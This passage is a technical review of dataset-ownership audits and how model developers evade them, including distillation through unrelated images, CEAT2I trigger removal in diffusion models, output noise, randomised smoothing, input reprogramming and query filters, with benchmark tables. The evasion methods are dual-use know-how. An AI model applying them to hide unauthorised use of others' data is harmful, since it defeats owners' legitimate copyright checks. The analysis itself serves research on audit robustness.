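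The new method had no failures and its best rivals, ABD and IPRemoval, had one each, but ABD came close to having none. It failed only against Isotope, with a p-value of 0.007, and would have evaded it at a threshold of 0.001. IPRemoval failed more clearly, since Narcissus still worked 56% of the time. The methods differed more consistently in accuracy, where both rivals usually fell well short of the new method.

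### Owners who expect distillation

An owner could try to make the signal less exclusive by planting it in the pictures a developer is likely to use for distillation. Zhu and colleagues simulated an owner who knows the developer will use ImageNet. The owner takes 500 ImageNet photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, labels them "plane" and adds them to CIFAR-10. Later, the owner checks whether the suspect model classifies tench as planes.

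An older method of selecting unrelated images let through 254 photographs of tench, and the resulting student classified tench as planes 70% of the time. The new method let through fewer than ten, and the rate was 17%. The vision-language model does not classify tench as planes, so its output differs from the teacher's.

Zhu and colleagues count the student's 17% rate as evasion because it is below their 30% threshold, but it might still be usable evidence. If an unmarked model labeled 10% of tench photographs as planes, the probability that it would do so for at least 87 of 500 new ones (17.4%) would be less than one in a million. But Zhu and colleagues do not report the rate for an unmarked model, so it is unclear whether the student's rate is unusual.

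They also tested a trigger designed to survive distillation. The test unrealistically let the owner control the teacher's training. The strongest version of the trigger worked on 94% of images for the student, but also on 93% for a model that had never used the data. A weaker version worked on 78% and 72%, respectively. The trigger reaches the student only when it is strong enough to fool almost any classifier, so its success no longer shows that a model used the dataset.

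Another possible defence is to entangle the mark with features the model needs for its normal work. Zhu and colleagues tested EWE, which does this by changing how the teacher trains, but its success rate in the students stayed below 5%. A dataset owner could not use EWE in practice because the developer controls training.

These tests suggest a simple fix is unlikely, but the researchers who designed the attack also chose the defences. They did not test a new audit based on what distillation preserves, which is the teacher's way of solving the task. They also experimented only on image classifiers. Distilling a language model from watermarked text can leave a detectable trace, because in that case the student trains directly on text that carries the signal.

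### Removing marks from text-to-image models

Zhu and colleagues say that their method does not carry over directly to text-to-image models, where the owner examines generated pictures rather than labels. Developers often personalise these models by fine-tuning a general one, such as Stable Diffusion, on a small collection in a particular style. An owner can mark that collection by adding a trigger word to some captions and either adding a logo to the matching pictures or replacing them with a fixed image. If a suspect model produces the logo or the fixed image whenever a prompt contains the trigger word, the owner has evidence that it was trained on the collection.

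In *Towards Dataset Copyright Evasion Attack against Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show that a developer with the whole marked collection can undo this. Their method, CEAT2I, relies on the strength of the planted link. Early in fine-tuning, the model's internal calculations change more for marked examples than for clean ones, so the developer can identify the marked examples. The developer can then find the trigger word in their captions, because removing it changes the model's internal response unusually strongly.

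The developer then edits the layers that connect text to pictures. The edit aims to make a caption with the trigger produce the same response as the caption without it, while keeping the usual response to clean captions. Finding the edit is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it needs no further training.

Gao and colleagues tested CEAT2I against four marks on collections of Pokémon, buildings and flowers, with 20% of the examples marked. It reduced the marks' average success rate from between 92% and 98% to between 1% and 3%. The best earlier method reduced the average to between 11% and 14% and worked poorly on small logos. When the trigger word appeared at random positions in the Pokémon captions, the success rate was 47% after the earlier method and 2.5% after CEAT2I.

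Editing the weights lowered the average picture-quality score by at most 0.6 points out of 100. The score compares generated pictures with real ones from the collection. But the editing formula uses the model's weights from before fine-tuning, so it may undo some of what the edited layers learned about the style. The comparison includes no score for the general model before fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell how much of the style survives.

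An owner could choose a trigger that causes less internal change. Gao and colleagues searched for a four-token trigger with this property and tested it in one experiment on the Pokémon collection. It worked 98% of the time before the attack and 3% after it. They suggest that a trigger optimised on the owner's model doesn't transfer well to the developer's. They marked at least 10% of the examples in every test, so it is unclear how well the method finds a much rarer mark.

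CEAT2I also depends on finding a trigger word. The marks that Wang and colleagues erased by cleaning the images appear in whatever the model generates, so there may be no trigger word to find.

The developer's choice of fine-tuning method can reduce detection nearly as much as deliberately removing the mark. In the same experiments on Pokémon pictures, Wang and colleagues detected the DIAGNOSIS mark 98% of the time after standard fine-tuning but only 18% of the time after DreamBooth, a common method for personalising a model. They detected the DiffusionShield mark close to 100% of the time under every method, even when the developer mixed marked and unmarked pictures.

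An expert suggested to Zhu and colleagues that SIREN, a mark tied closely to the normal features of the pictures, might resist their kind of attack. When Wang and colleagues tested SIREN, its detection accuracy was only 52% to 58%, close to guessing, before anyone tried to remove the mark. They fine-tuned the model for 50 steps, which may have been too few for it to learn the mark.

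## Changing how the deployed model answers

A developer can also try to evade an audit without changing the finished model, by adding noise to its answers, altering queries before they reach it, or refusing queries that look like part of one. These changes can only hide the owner's mark, because it stays in the weights.

The table shows Shao and colleagues' results for seven such changes on CIFAR-10. As before, bold marks a failed audit, however much accuracy the model lost. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is the watermark success rate and the second is the p-value, which determines the verdict. A p-value shown as 0 was too small to print. The nearest-neighbour and support-vector filters are the benchmark's two outlier detectors.

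| Audit (measure) | No attack | Output noise | Feature noise | Smoothing | Reprogramming | Support-vector filter | Nearest-neighbour filter | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference (score) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | **0.00** | **0.00** | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Rapid (score) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 | **0.19** | **0.25** | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Dataset inference (p-value) | 10⁻²⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | **0.09** | 10⁻³ | **0.36** | 10⁻⁴ |
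| Data-use auditing (share of pairs needed, full outputs) | 17% | 31% | 30% | 1% | 52% | 38% | 56% | 48% |
| Backdoor mark with a target label | 100%; 0 | 100%; 0 | 100%; 0 | **100%; 1** | **9.5%; 1** | **1.79%; 1** | 99.6%; 0 | 81%; 0 |
| Untargeted mark, poison-label | 87%; 0 | 89%; 0 | 90%; 0 | **88%; 1** | **26%; 1** | 87%; 0 | 90%; 0 | 88%; 0 |
| Untargeted mark, clean-label | 75%; 10⁻⁶⁰ | 77%; 10⁻⁹⁷ | 76%; 10⁻⁹⁷ | **99%; 1** | **76%; 1** | 77%; 10⁻⁸⁹ | 38%; 10⁻⁸² | **72%; 1** |
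| ZeroMark | 100%; 10⁻¹³⁷ | **100%; 1** | **100%; 1** | **100%; 1** | **11%; 1** | 100%; 10⁻¹²³ | 100%; 10⁻¹³⁰ | 100%; 10⁻¹⁴³ |
| Domain watermark (success rate) | 67% | 61% | 61% | 63% | **11.5%** | 62% | **14%** | **6%** |
| Change in accuracy, all tests (points) | – | 0 to −0.4 | +3 to −0.7 | −2 to −17 | +2 to −24 | −1 | −3 to −5 | −6 to −10 |

The membership score of 0.50 under SCALE-UP sits exactly on the cut-off, so it could count either way.

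### Noise on answers

Output noise adds a random amount to the score the model gives each label, and feature noise adds random amounts to values computed inside the network. Unlike DP-SGD, neither changes the weights.

Eight of the nine audits still detected the data under both kinds of noise. A strong trigger moves the target label's probability from almost 0 to almost 1, and modest noise cannot hide a change that large. Audits that pool many queries also reduce the noise, since averaging *k* answers divides it by √*k*.

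ZeroMark failed because it sends queries exactly where noise does the most damage. Guo, Li and colleagues, in *ZeroMark*, first move an ordinary image to the decision boundary, where the target label and another label are tied. The owner then submits *N* copies of it, each with a tiny random change *ε*. In simplified form, the owner records *s* = +1 if a copy gets the target label and *s* = −1 if it does not, and computes

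direction ≈ (*s*₁*ε*₁ + *s*₂*ε*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*ε*ₙ) / *N*.

The average adds changes that push the image towards the target label and subtracts the others, so it points in the direction that most favours that label. In a marked model, this direction resembles the trigger. But when two labels are tied, a little noise in the scores can determine which one ranks higher, so the signs become almost random and the changes cancel out.

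The signal is fairly weak even before the service adds noise to its answers. When Guo and colleagues tested a small patch as the trigger, about 74% of the similarity scores for the target label overlapped with those for other labels, so their test uses only the highest scores. An owner could repeat each query and average out the noise, but an audit already takes about 30 minutes on CIFAR-10. Reducing the noise tenfold would take 100 times as many queries, or about 50 hours at the same speed. Repetition would not help if the service always gave the same noisy answer to the same query.

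### Clean-label marks under slighter noise

Du and colleagues found noise much more damaging to some marks. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the model's normalised outputs, audit accuracy for clean-label marks with a target label fell from between 74% and 87% to between 49% and 56% in eleven of twelve tests. In the twelfth, it was 76%. If the tests contained equal numbers of marked and unmarked cases, random guessing would be 50% accurate.

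This is consistent with the benchmark, which includes no clean-label mark with a target label. The two studies broadly agree on the marks that both tested. In the tests by Du and colleagues, audits of poison-label marks with a target label were still right 88% to 97% of the time, and audits of untargeted marks 73% to 83%.

The noise levels are harder to compare. Shao and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.5, which looks 50 times larger, but they probably added the noise to the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. They cannot have added it to the probabilities themselves, because that would have changed roughly a third of a confident ten-class model's answers, and accuracy fell by less than half a point.

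Clean-label marks may be vulnerable because they shift the probabilities only slightly. Du and colleagues also write that these marks do not work well when the owner can see only labels, which suggests that the evidence lies in small differences between probabilities. If so, the owner might recover the evidence by pooling more queries. Over 100 pairs of triggered and ordinary images, independent noise of 0.01 would add an error of only about 0.14 percentage points to the average difference.

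The noise also sometimes reduced the accuracy of the developer's model. Models with clean-label marks lost almost no accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they lost 5 to 7 points on CIFAR-100 and 10 to 13 on PubFig.

### Smoothing and its two verdicts

Randomised smoothing adds noise to the query instead of the answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes a version that runs many noisy copies of an input through the model and returns the most common label, or abstains if the vote is too close. Shao and colleagues average the model's outputs over 30 noisy copies. Both make the answer depend less on fine details of any one image.

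Under smoothing, the target-label trigger still worked on every test image, but the audit's p-value rose from 0 to 1. The results for both untargeted marks conflict in the same way, and the clean-label mark caused more errors than it did before smoothing. The marks' effects on the model's answers therefore indicate that it learned them, even though the audit found no evidence of this.

Shao and colleagues do not explain this, but the two measures use different parts of the answer. The success rate counts how often the model ranks the target label first. The p-value in the test by Li, Zhu and colleagues depends on whether the trigger raises the target label's probability by more than a margin, which they set at 0.2. For example, a smoothed model with ten classes might give the target label a probability of 22% with the trigger and 9% without it. If the other nine labels share the remaining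 78% about equally, the target label comes first every time, and the success rate is 100%. But the trigger has raised the probability by only 13 points, less than the 20-point margin, so the test finds nothing.

Both results can be true only if smoothing made the probabilities much flatter. Averaging over copies that get different labels flattens them, and so would a difference in how the benchmark scaled the smoothed outputs. The membership score of 0.00 also suggests unusually flat outputs, because the same test gave 0.54 for data that an ordinary model had never seen.

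The success rate is the better measure here, because the developer did use the data and the model still shows the planted behaviour. An auditor could recover the evidence by counting how often triggered images receive the target label. If a model not trained on the data gave that label to one triggered image in ten, the probability of it doing so for all 100 test images would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Li, Zhu and colleagues also have a label-only test, but it ranks labels by class number, so they advise choosing a target label near the middle of the list, which a simple count doesn't require.

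The owner could also drop the margin, as in the version of the probability test that *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) describes. A consistent rise of 13 points would then easily be significant, but the owner would again need unmarked models for comparison.

The conflict also appeared on ImageNet and in models that started from pretrained weights. In both cases, the target-label trigger worked 100% of the time and the p-value was 1. Data-use auditing became much easier on CIFAR-10, where it needed 1% of the pairs instead of 17%. Smoothing also lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points in most tests, and by almost 17 in the ZeroMark test.

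### Reprogramming the input

Simple ways of cleaning a query force a trade-off. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *REFINE*, tested shrinking and padding images, as well as masking parts of them and having a network fill in the gaps. Stronger changes suppressed the trigger better but also made the model less accurate. They explain the trade-off with a bound:

average change in the model's predictions ≤ 2*α*√*K* · *W*

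Here *K* is the number of classes, *α* is a factor that depends on the data, and *W* measures how far the transformation moves the model's internal features. A gentle transformation keeps *W* small, which preserves the right answers on ordinary images but also limits how much the wrong answers on triggered images can change.

Their own method, REFINE, avoids this by changing what the model's outputs mean. The developer first reassigns the labels, so that the output for "truck" might now stand for "cat". They then train a network to transform images so that the unchanged classifier responds to a cat as if it were a truck, and a final step translates "truck" back into "cat". Because the transformation has to alter the picture heavily, a trigger is unlikely to survive it. However, the bound only permits a large change in predictions and does not guarantee that the trigger will stop working.

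Chen and colleagues designed this method for people who obtain a model from someone else and fear that it contains a backdoor. They need unlabelled images similar to the training data, but they don't have to change the model's weights.

In the benchmark, reprogramming made eight of the nine audits fail. The ninth, data-use auditing, still worked but needed 52% of the pairs. The target-label trigger's success rate fell to 9.5%, about the rate for an unmarked model, while accuracy fell by three points.

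Only five of the eight evasions are convincing, each with an accuracy loss of two or three points. Two others exceeded the benchmark's own limit on accuracy loss: accuracy fell by more than 11 points in the test of the poison-label untargeted mark and by 24 in the test of the domain watermark. In the remaining case, the clean-label untargeted mark failed only on its p-value. The reprogrammed model misclassified 76% of triggered images but 15% of ordinary ones, so an auditor who counted errors would still have found the mark.

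On ImageNet, two of the nine audits failed before any attack. Reprogramming defeated six of the other seven and lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points. Data-use auditing again withstood it. Reprogramming did defeat data-use auditing when the developer had fine-tuned a pretrained model on CIFAR-10, but accuracy then fell by just over 10 points. Reprogramming also did not always remove the trigger, which still worked 94% of the time in the ImageNet test of ZeroMark, although ZeroMark did not detect it.

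### Filtering unusual queries

The nearest-neighbour filter compares a query with clean examples, and the support-vector filter learns a boundary around normal inputs. SCALE-UP needs no clean data because it relies on the model's own answers.

The support-vector filter cut the target-label trigger's success rate from 100% to 1.79% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The rate for the poison-label untargeted mark stayed at 87.39%, so the filter probably let queries carrying that mark through.

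Even a filter that caught them might not have helped, because the owner of an untargeted mark looks for wrong labels, and a random label is wrong nine times out of ten when there are ten classes. The owner of a domain watermark looks for correct answers instead, and both refusals and random labels make those less frequent. SCALE-UP and the nearest-neighbour filter defeated the domain watermark's audit.

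It is unclear how reliably the support-vector filter works. The model in the ZeroMark test also carried a blended trigger with a target label, and that trigger still worked 100% of the time behind the same filter. ZeroMark itself survived all three filters, as expected, because it never submits the trigger. It is useful alongside an ordinary trigger test because the noise that defeated ZeroMark left the trigger fully detectable.

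### What refusals reveal

An auditor has to decide how to score a refusal. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), a paper on copied language models, counts invalid or ambiguous answers as failures to match. This protects innocent developers, but in a dataset audit the same rule would help a guilty developer whose model refuses to answer. An auditor who records refusals separately keeps the information without treating it as proof.

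A model may refuse a query for many innocent reasons. *Dataset ownership verification with invisible backdoors* points out that commercial machine-learning services may run defences against malicious backdoors that also disable owners' marks. A smoothed model that abstains on close votes will also refuse many queries near a decision boundary, where dataset inference and ZeroMark send their queries.

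Which queries a service refuses can be more informative than how many it refuses. Suppose the owner picks the secret trigger at random from 100 similar patterns before releasing the data, and later submits the same images with each of the 100 patterns. If the service's model never used the data, the secret pattern is no more likely than any other to be refused most often, so its chance is one in 100, ignoring ties. If the service does refuse it most often, the owner has a result with a p-value of 0.01 without having seen any planted answers.

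This test would work best against a filter like SCALE-UP, which reacts to the link the model has learned between the trigger and a label. A filter that rejects anything unusual might refuse all 100 patterns equally often, and the owner would then learn only that a filter exists. Shao and colleagues did not test refusals as evidence, so it is unclear how often refusals would expose a developer. Submitting the patterns would also show the operator the secret trigger, though mixed in with 99 others.

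Random answers can also be detected. If the service picks a new random label each time, repeating a query will produce contradictory answers, while an ordinary classifier gives the same label every time. Added noise or smoothing could also cause contradictions, but mainly on images near a decision boundary.

### Public access and access to the weights

These methods hide evidence only from auditors who have to use the public interface. An auditor who has the weights can run the original classifier without the noise, smoothing, input transformation or filter. They can also test the trigger without revealing it to the developer, and calculate the directions that ZeroMark has to estimate from thousands of noisy labels.

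Some audits can use the weights directly. *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings* (2022) describes white-box and black-box tests for radioactive data. The white-box test uses the final layer's weights, which the changes in this phase don't affect. The white-box version of dataset inference doesn't rely on the service's answers either.

The auditor needs the weights of the deployed model. A developer could hand over a different model, so the auditor should check that it answers ordinary queries much as the public service does. Smoothing and noise will cause some differences, which the developer should be able to reproduce by supplying the rest of the system. A developer who uses reprogramming might present the transformation network and the classifier as a single model, so the auditor would have to separate them and test the classifier alone.

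An auditor without the weights can still ask for both labels and probabilities. Having both helps because the smoothed models passed the probability test while their labels clearly showed the mark. Access to the weights helps only if they still contain the evidence. If the developer has deployed a student distilled through unrelated images, the auditor would also need the teacher's weights, which the developer may have deleted.

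## Which audits fail at which phase, and how far the pattern holds

Many of the evasions that Shao and colleagues recorded came from attacks that greatly reduced the model's accuracy. For attacks made before training, audits failed in 18 of their 45 CIFAR-10 tests, but the accuracy loss stayed within the benchmark's ten-point limit in only 9 of those. For attacks made during training, audits failed in 27 tests, and the loss stayed within the limit in only 9, mainly because DP-SGD always exceeded it.

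The table below leaves out every test in which the model lost more than ten points. "Usually fails" means that the audit failed in more than 60% of the remaining tests, and "usually survives" means that it failed in fewer than 40%. The last column comes from the distillation attack by Zhu and colleagues, which lowered accuracy by about one to three points on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

| Audit | Altered data | Altered training | Altered answers | Distillation through unrelated images |
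|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership tests | Usually survives | Usually survives | Usually survives | Usually fails |
| Dataset inference | Usually survives | Usually fails | Usually survives | Usually fails |
| Data-use auditing | Usually survives | Usually survives | Usually survives | Usually fails |
| Poison-label marks | Mixed | Usually survives | Usually survives | Usually fails |
| Clean-label marks | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Usually fails |
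| ZeroMark | Mixed | Usually fails | Mixed | Not tested |
| Domain watermark | Usually survives | Usually fails | Usually survives | Usually fails |

Some of these entries rest on only two or three tests. They also count attacks, but a developer needs only one that works. For example, the domain watermark survived most changes to the data, but the autoencoder erased it. Each of the nine audits failed against at least one attack that stayed within the limit, so Shao and colleagues' conclusion that none is robust holds even under this stricter count.

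### The pattern and its exceptions

Shao and colleagues conclude that, in general, decoupling works against internal-feature audits, removal works against planted marks, and strong marks with changed labels resist evasion better than milder ones.

The evidence for the lesson about decoupling is weak once attacks must stay within the accuracy limit. Shao and colleagues cite data synthesis and DP-SGD, but only synthesis defeated any of these audits within that limit, namely membership inference and data-use auditing. Adding noise to the model's answers defeated none. Dataset inference doesn't fit the lesson. No decoupling attack defeated it within the limit, but the autoencoder, adversarial training, reprogramming and the nearest-neighbour filter did, and researchers designed those to deal with planted patterns or hostile inputs. Anything that moves the decision boundary or alters the queries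 can disturb this audit.

The lesson about removal has better support. Adversarial training defeated the clean-label mark, ZeroMark and the domain watermark, but not the two poison-label marks. The autoencoder was an exception. It erased both poison-label marks but left the clean-label one in place.

Poison-label marks probably don't last longest, either. They survived every change to training, but across all three benchmark phases the target-label mark failed in 4 of 12 tests within the limit, while data-use auditing failed in 2 of 14. The comparison is close because data-use auditing sometimes needed nearly all its pairs to reach a verdict, and one of the mark's four failures was the smoothing test, in which the trigger still worked every time.

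Different attacks defeated these two audits, so owners might benefit from using both. Synthesis, DP-SGD and sample splitting defeated data-use auditing but not the target-label mark. The wavelet filter, the autoencoder, smoothing, reprogramming and the support-vector filter defeated the mark but not data-use auditing. On CIFAR-10, at least one of the two audits detected the data under each individual attack in the benchmark, regardless of how much accuracy the model lost. Shao and colleagues tested the audits on separate models, so it is unclear whether both would work as well on one dataset. Distillation would probably defeat both, because Zhu and colleagues used it to evade a target-label mark and an audit with the same design as data-use auditing.

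### Larger images and pretrained models

Shao and colleagues repeated some of the attacks in two other settings. In one, the developer trains MobileViT, a small transformer, from scratch on 100 classes of ImageNet. The owner still builds any auxiliary models with ResNet-18, so the owner no longer benefits from knowing the developer's architecture. In the other, the developer starts with a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and fine-tunes it on CIFAR-10.

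The table shows how many audits each attack defeated within the ten-point limit. It includes only audits that detected the data when there was no attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 from scratch (9 working audits) | ImageNet from scratch (7 working audits) | CIFAR-10 after pretraining (8 working audits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Adversarial training, FGSM only | 4 | 0 | Not tested |
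| Adversarial training, three methods | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Randomised smoothing | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Reprogramming | 6 | 6 | 5 |

On ImageNet, the clean-label untargeted mark and the domain watermark gave no signal even without an attack. The model misclassified 20% of the images carrying the clean-label trigger, compared with roughly 27% of ordinary images. It classified none of the domain watermark's specially hard images correctly. The model had not learned either mark, so counting these cases as evasions would credit every attack with two successes it did not cause. Dataset inference has the same problem in the pretrained setting, where its p-value was 0.06 before any attack.

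The autoencoder's result changed most. On ImageNet it lowered accuracy by about two to four points and defeated none of the seven working audits. The target-label trigger still worked 91% of the time, and the p-value of dataset inference fell from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹², so the evidence was stronger with the attack than without it. Shao and colleagues list the autoencoder among the attacks that frequently defeated audits in this setting, but their figures do not support that.

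The autoencoder again defeated ZeroMark, the domain watermark and both poison-label marks when the developer fine-tuned a pretrained model on CIFAR-10, so the difference must come from the images or the architecture, not from pretraining. A pattern blended across the whole picture may survive compression better in larger images. If so, a developer could compress the images harder, but the model would probably lose more accuracy.

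Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 10 points on ImageNet, compared with about 4 on CIFAR-10. The FGSM version defeated data-use auditing, the target-label mark and ZeroMark, but lowered accuracy by 11 to 12.5 points. The version that combines three methods defeated none of the working audits when the owner could see full outputs. When the owner could see only labels, data-use auditing went through all its pairs without reaching a verdict, and the model's accuracy fell by only nine points.

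The zeros in the ImageNet column depend partly on the 10-point limit. Smoothing made four audits fail on ImageNet, but with losses of 10.2 to 13.8 points. If the limit were 14 points, the entry would be four for smoothing and three for FGSM. A developer who badly needed to hide the data might accept losses that large.

Of the five attacks, only reprogramming worked well in all three settings, but an auditor who obtains the original classifier can bypass it.

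Smoothing had unpredictable effects on the pretrained model. It lowered accuracy by less than one point in the domain-watermark test but by 24 points in the test of the target-label mark. It even helped dataset inference, lowering its p-value from 0.06 to 10⁻⁴. As in the models trained from scratch, only the p-values show that smoothing evaded the untargeted marks.

### Combining attacks

A developer can use several attacks at once, and Shao and colleagues conclude that this makes evasion much more effective. They tried three combinations: the autoencoder with adversarial training and reprogramming; the wavelet filter with DP-SGD and smoothing; and the wavelet filter with reprogramming. They report that the combination with DP-SGD defeated all nine audits but damaged the model, and that the other two defeated nearly all the audits.

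The domain-watermark test shows why that conclusion needs care.

| Attack | Model accuracy | Watermark success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 67% |
| Autoencoder, adversarial training and reprogramming | 77% | 37% |
| Wavelet filter, DP-SGD and smoothing | 64% | 0.1% |
| Wavelet filter and reprogramming | 43% | 7% |

The autoencoder, adversarial training and reprogramming each cut the audit's success rate to below 12%. When all three were combined, the rate was 37%, above the benchmark's 25% cut-off, so the audit withstood the combination even though each attack alone had defeated it. Reprogramming may explain this. Used alone, it lowered accuracy by 24 points in this test, more than the combination did, which suggests that its results vary a lot between training runs.

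Shao and colleagues mention the loss of utility only for the combination with DP-SGD. Combining the wavelet filter with reprogramming reduced utility even more, halving the model's accuracy. Combined attacks threaten an owner who relies on two complementary audits, but a developer also has to account for the combined damage that the steps do to the model.

### Computing time

Shao and colleagues timed each attack on a single graphics card, from preparing the data to testing the finished model. The figures are multiples of ordinary training time.

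| Type of attack | Time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Filters and autoencoder | Similar to one another and far below synthesis |
| Data synthesis | About 65 |
| Attacks during training | 1.5 to 13.6 |
| Changes to the deployed model's answers | Close to 1 |

Synthesis is slow because the developer has to train a diffusion model and then generate a whole dataset with it. If ordinary training took 20 minutes, synthesis would take almost 22 hours. That slowdown is manageable for a small classifier but a serious burden for a large model.

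The figure for changed answers is somewhat misleading because it covers a single pass through training and testing, and training takes up most of that time. A deployed service must repeat the smoothing for every query. Smoothing uses 30 noisy copies of each image, so every answer takes about 30 times as much computation. For a service with millions of users, this could add up to far more computation than synthesis, which the developer does only once.

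The computing time these attacks need gives owners little protection overall. Synthesis was the slowest attack, while reprogramming and the autoencoder were much faster and defeated more audits within the limit. The distillation attack by Zhu and colleagues took only minutes.

### Why two benchmarks disagree

Du and colleagues reach a much more reassuring conclusion than Shao and colleagues, who find no audit robust enough. Du and colleagues describe radioactive data and poison-label marks with a target label as strongly robust, because audits using them lost at most 11.3 points of accuracy under any of their adversarial attacks. The two groups disagree mostly because they tested different things and scored them differently.

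The two benchmarks differ most in the attacks they used. Du and colleagues used data augmentation with DP-SGD, fine-tuning on clean data, Neural Cleanse and noise on outputs. They did not try autoencoders, adversarial training or reprogramming, which caused much of the damage to audits in the other benchmark. Both groups found that poison-label marks with a target label survived DP-SGD and output noise.

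The two papers also tested different audits. Shao and colleagues did not test radioactive data, while Du and colleagues did not test ZeroMark or the domain watermark. Du and colleagues also tested three audits that leave the data unchanged, but only without an attack. Those audits were right 72% to 82% of the time on CIFAR-10, against up to 97% for planted marks. The reassuring conclusion therefore applies to certain marks and does not cover how well internal-feature audits resist evasion.

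Du and colleagues report audit accuracy, which falls gradually, whereas Shao and colleagues report whether each audit passes or fails at a cut-off. In one of Du and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse reduced the accuracy of a target-label audit from 96.2% to 84.9%. They count this as robust, and the evidence does hold up fairly well on average. But if the audit were wrong equally often about guilty and innocent developers, it would wrongly accuse about 15% of the innocent ones, three times the usual 5%.

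A pass-or-fail score has the opposite weakness, in that a small change can reverse the result. The autoencoder raised the p-value of dataset inference on CIFAR-10 to 0.08, which the benchmark counted as an evasion. A p-value of 0.04 would have counted as a detection.

Du and colleagues measure how much evidence a typical attack removes, while Shao and colleagues test whether any attack succeeds. A target-label mark can do well on the first test and fail the second. An owner should care more about the typical case if the developer trains in the ordinary way, but should assume the worst case if the developer has read this literature.

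Du and colleagues write that audits of one clean-label mark lost up to 40.94 points, but the largest fall in their table for that mark is 33.5. The general finding that output noise badly weakens audits of clean-label marks holds with either figure.

### Small marks and several owners

Du and colleagues called for a broader set of tools for testing audits. Four of these researchers also worked on Ren and colleagues' *DWBench*, which partly answers that call and is less favourable to marks. It adds two conditions that most earlier tests left out: several marks in the same data, and interference between users who mark data.

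In the earlier study, Du and colleagues found that, without an attack, marking 10% of CIFAR-10 instead of 1% raised audit accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.9 points, and they concluded that the marking rate made no significant difference. This finding is qualified by the results in *DWBench*, where marks became unstable at low rates. Ren and colleagues also found more false positives or weaker performance in realistic settings with several users.

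A developer who gathers images from the web may unknowingly collect images marked by several owners, and interference between the marks could weaken an audit that nobody was trying to evade. False positives are at least as serious, since an owner might accuse a developer who used another owner's marked data but none of theirs.

Ren and colleagues also conclude that classifiers and generators need different kinds of mark. Shao and colleagues left generators out of their benchmark. They argue that a single dataset is usually a tiny part of a generator's training data, that outputs change with the random seed, and that an owner sometimes has only a suspicious picture, without access to the model that made it. They warn that testing attacks on audits that barely work even when nobody attacks them could give a misleading idea of the problem. The table at the start of this section should therefore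 not be applied to generators or language models.

### Training without labels

Another weakness of poison-label marks is that they work only if the developer uses the labels. In contrastive learning, the developer trains a network called an encoder on unlabelled images. A common method takes two randomly altered views of each image and trains the encoder to produce similar outputs for them. The developer can later add a small classifier for a particular task. Changing a label has no effect on the encoder, so the owner cannot use the marks that best survived altered training.

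Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, tested six ways of planting a trigger that need no changed labels. One of them, CTRL, adds a faint colour pattern to images of a chosen class, such as trucks. If *f* is the encoder, *x* the truck and *r* the pattern, the features of the marked image are roughly a mixture:

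*f*(marked image) ≈ (1 − *α*) · *f*(*x*) + *α* · *f*(*r*)

Here *α*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the pattern. Training increases the similarity between two views of the marked image. Multiplying out that similarity gives a term that compares the truck in one view with the pattern in the other:

*α*(1 − *α*) · [*f*(*x*) · *f*(*r*⁺) + *f*(*r*) · *f*(*x*⁺)]

The plus signs mark the second view. Increasing this term pulls the pattern's features towards those of trucks, so a classifier built on the encoder later labels other images containing the pattern as trucks.

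Dai and colleagues marked 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained encoders with the contrastive methods SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam. They then tried four of the marks on 100 classes of ImageNet. The table shows how often the trigger produced the chosen class.

| Mark | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder | About 10%, the chance rate | Not tested |
| SSL-Backdoor | 13–39% | Near chance |
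| CTRL | 98% with SimCLR, 93% with SimSiam, 66% with BYOL, about 10% with MoCo v2 | Near chance |
| BLTO | 91–93% | About 10 points lower |
| Noisy Alignment | Above 88% | About 85% with MoCo v2, close to 100% with the others |

Nobody was trying to evade an audit in these experiments. A developer who chose MoCo v2 instead of SimCLR would have removed CTRL's effect on the classifier without knowing it was there. PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder failed instead because their designs assume that the chosen class does not appear in the encoder's training data. CIFAR-10 contains thousands of ordinary truck images, which interfere with the link between trigger and class.

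Evidence can remain even when the success rate is low. Dai and colleagues noticed that images with the same trigger cluster in the encoder's feature space, whatever they show. They measure how densely these images cluster compared with clean ones, and adapt the test for owners who can see only a classifier's probabilities or labels. They conclude that SSL-Backdoor, CTRL, BLTO and Noisy Alignment can all serve as dataset marks, though they differ in how much they affect accuracy, how clearly an owner can verify them and how well they resist removal. An owner would need to run the same measurement on an unmarked encoder, because a conspicuous patch might make images cluster in any network's feature space.

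## Stronger audits, false accusations and evidence from outside the model

Several evasions left traces that a more sensitive test could detect, such as a trigger that still worked slightly more often than chance. But an owner who loosens a test to catch these traces may also accuse developers who never used the data. Even a slight loosening can cause a false accusation. When Kulkarni and colleagues tested X-Mark, the mark for chest X-rays, they avoided accusing an innocent model only because they required the target label's probability to rise by clearly more than 0.25. By their figures, the margin of 0.20 that Li, Zhu and colleagues used for their own mark would have given a p-value of about 0.02, enough to accuse the model.

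Evasion makes accusations less reliable even if the test's false positive rate stays the same. Suppose 1,000 developers could have used a dataset and 20 did. A test with a 5% false positive rate wrongly flags about 49 of the 980 innocent developers. If it also catches 18 of the 20 guilty ones, about 27% of its accusations are correct. If evasion reduces the number caught from 18 to 4, only about 8% of accusations are correct.

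### Forged evidence

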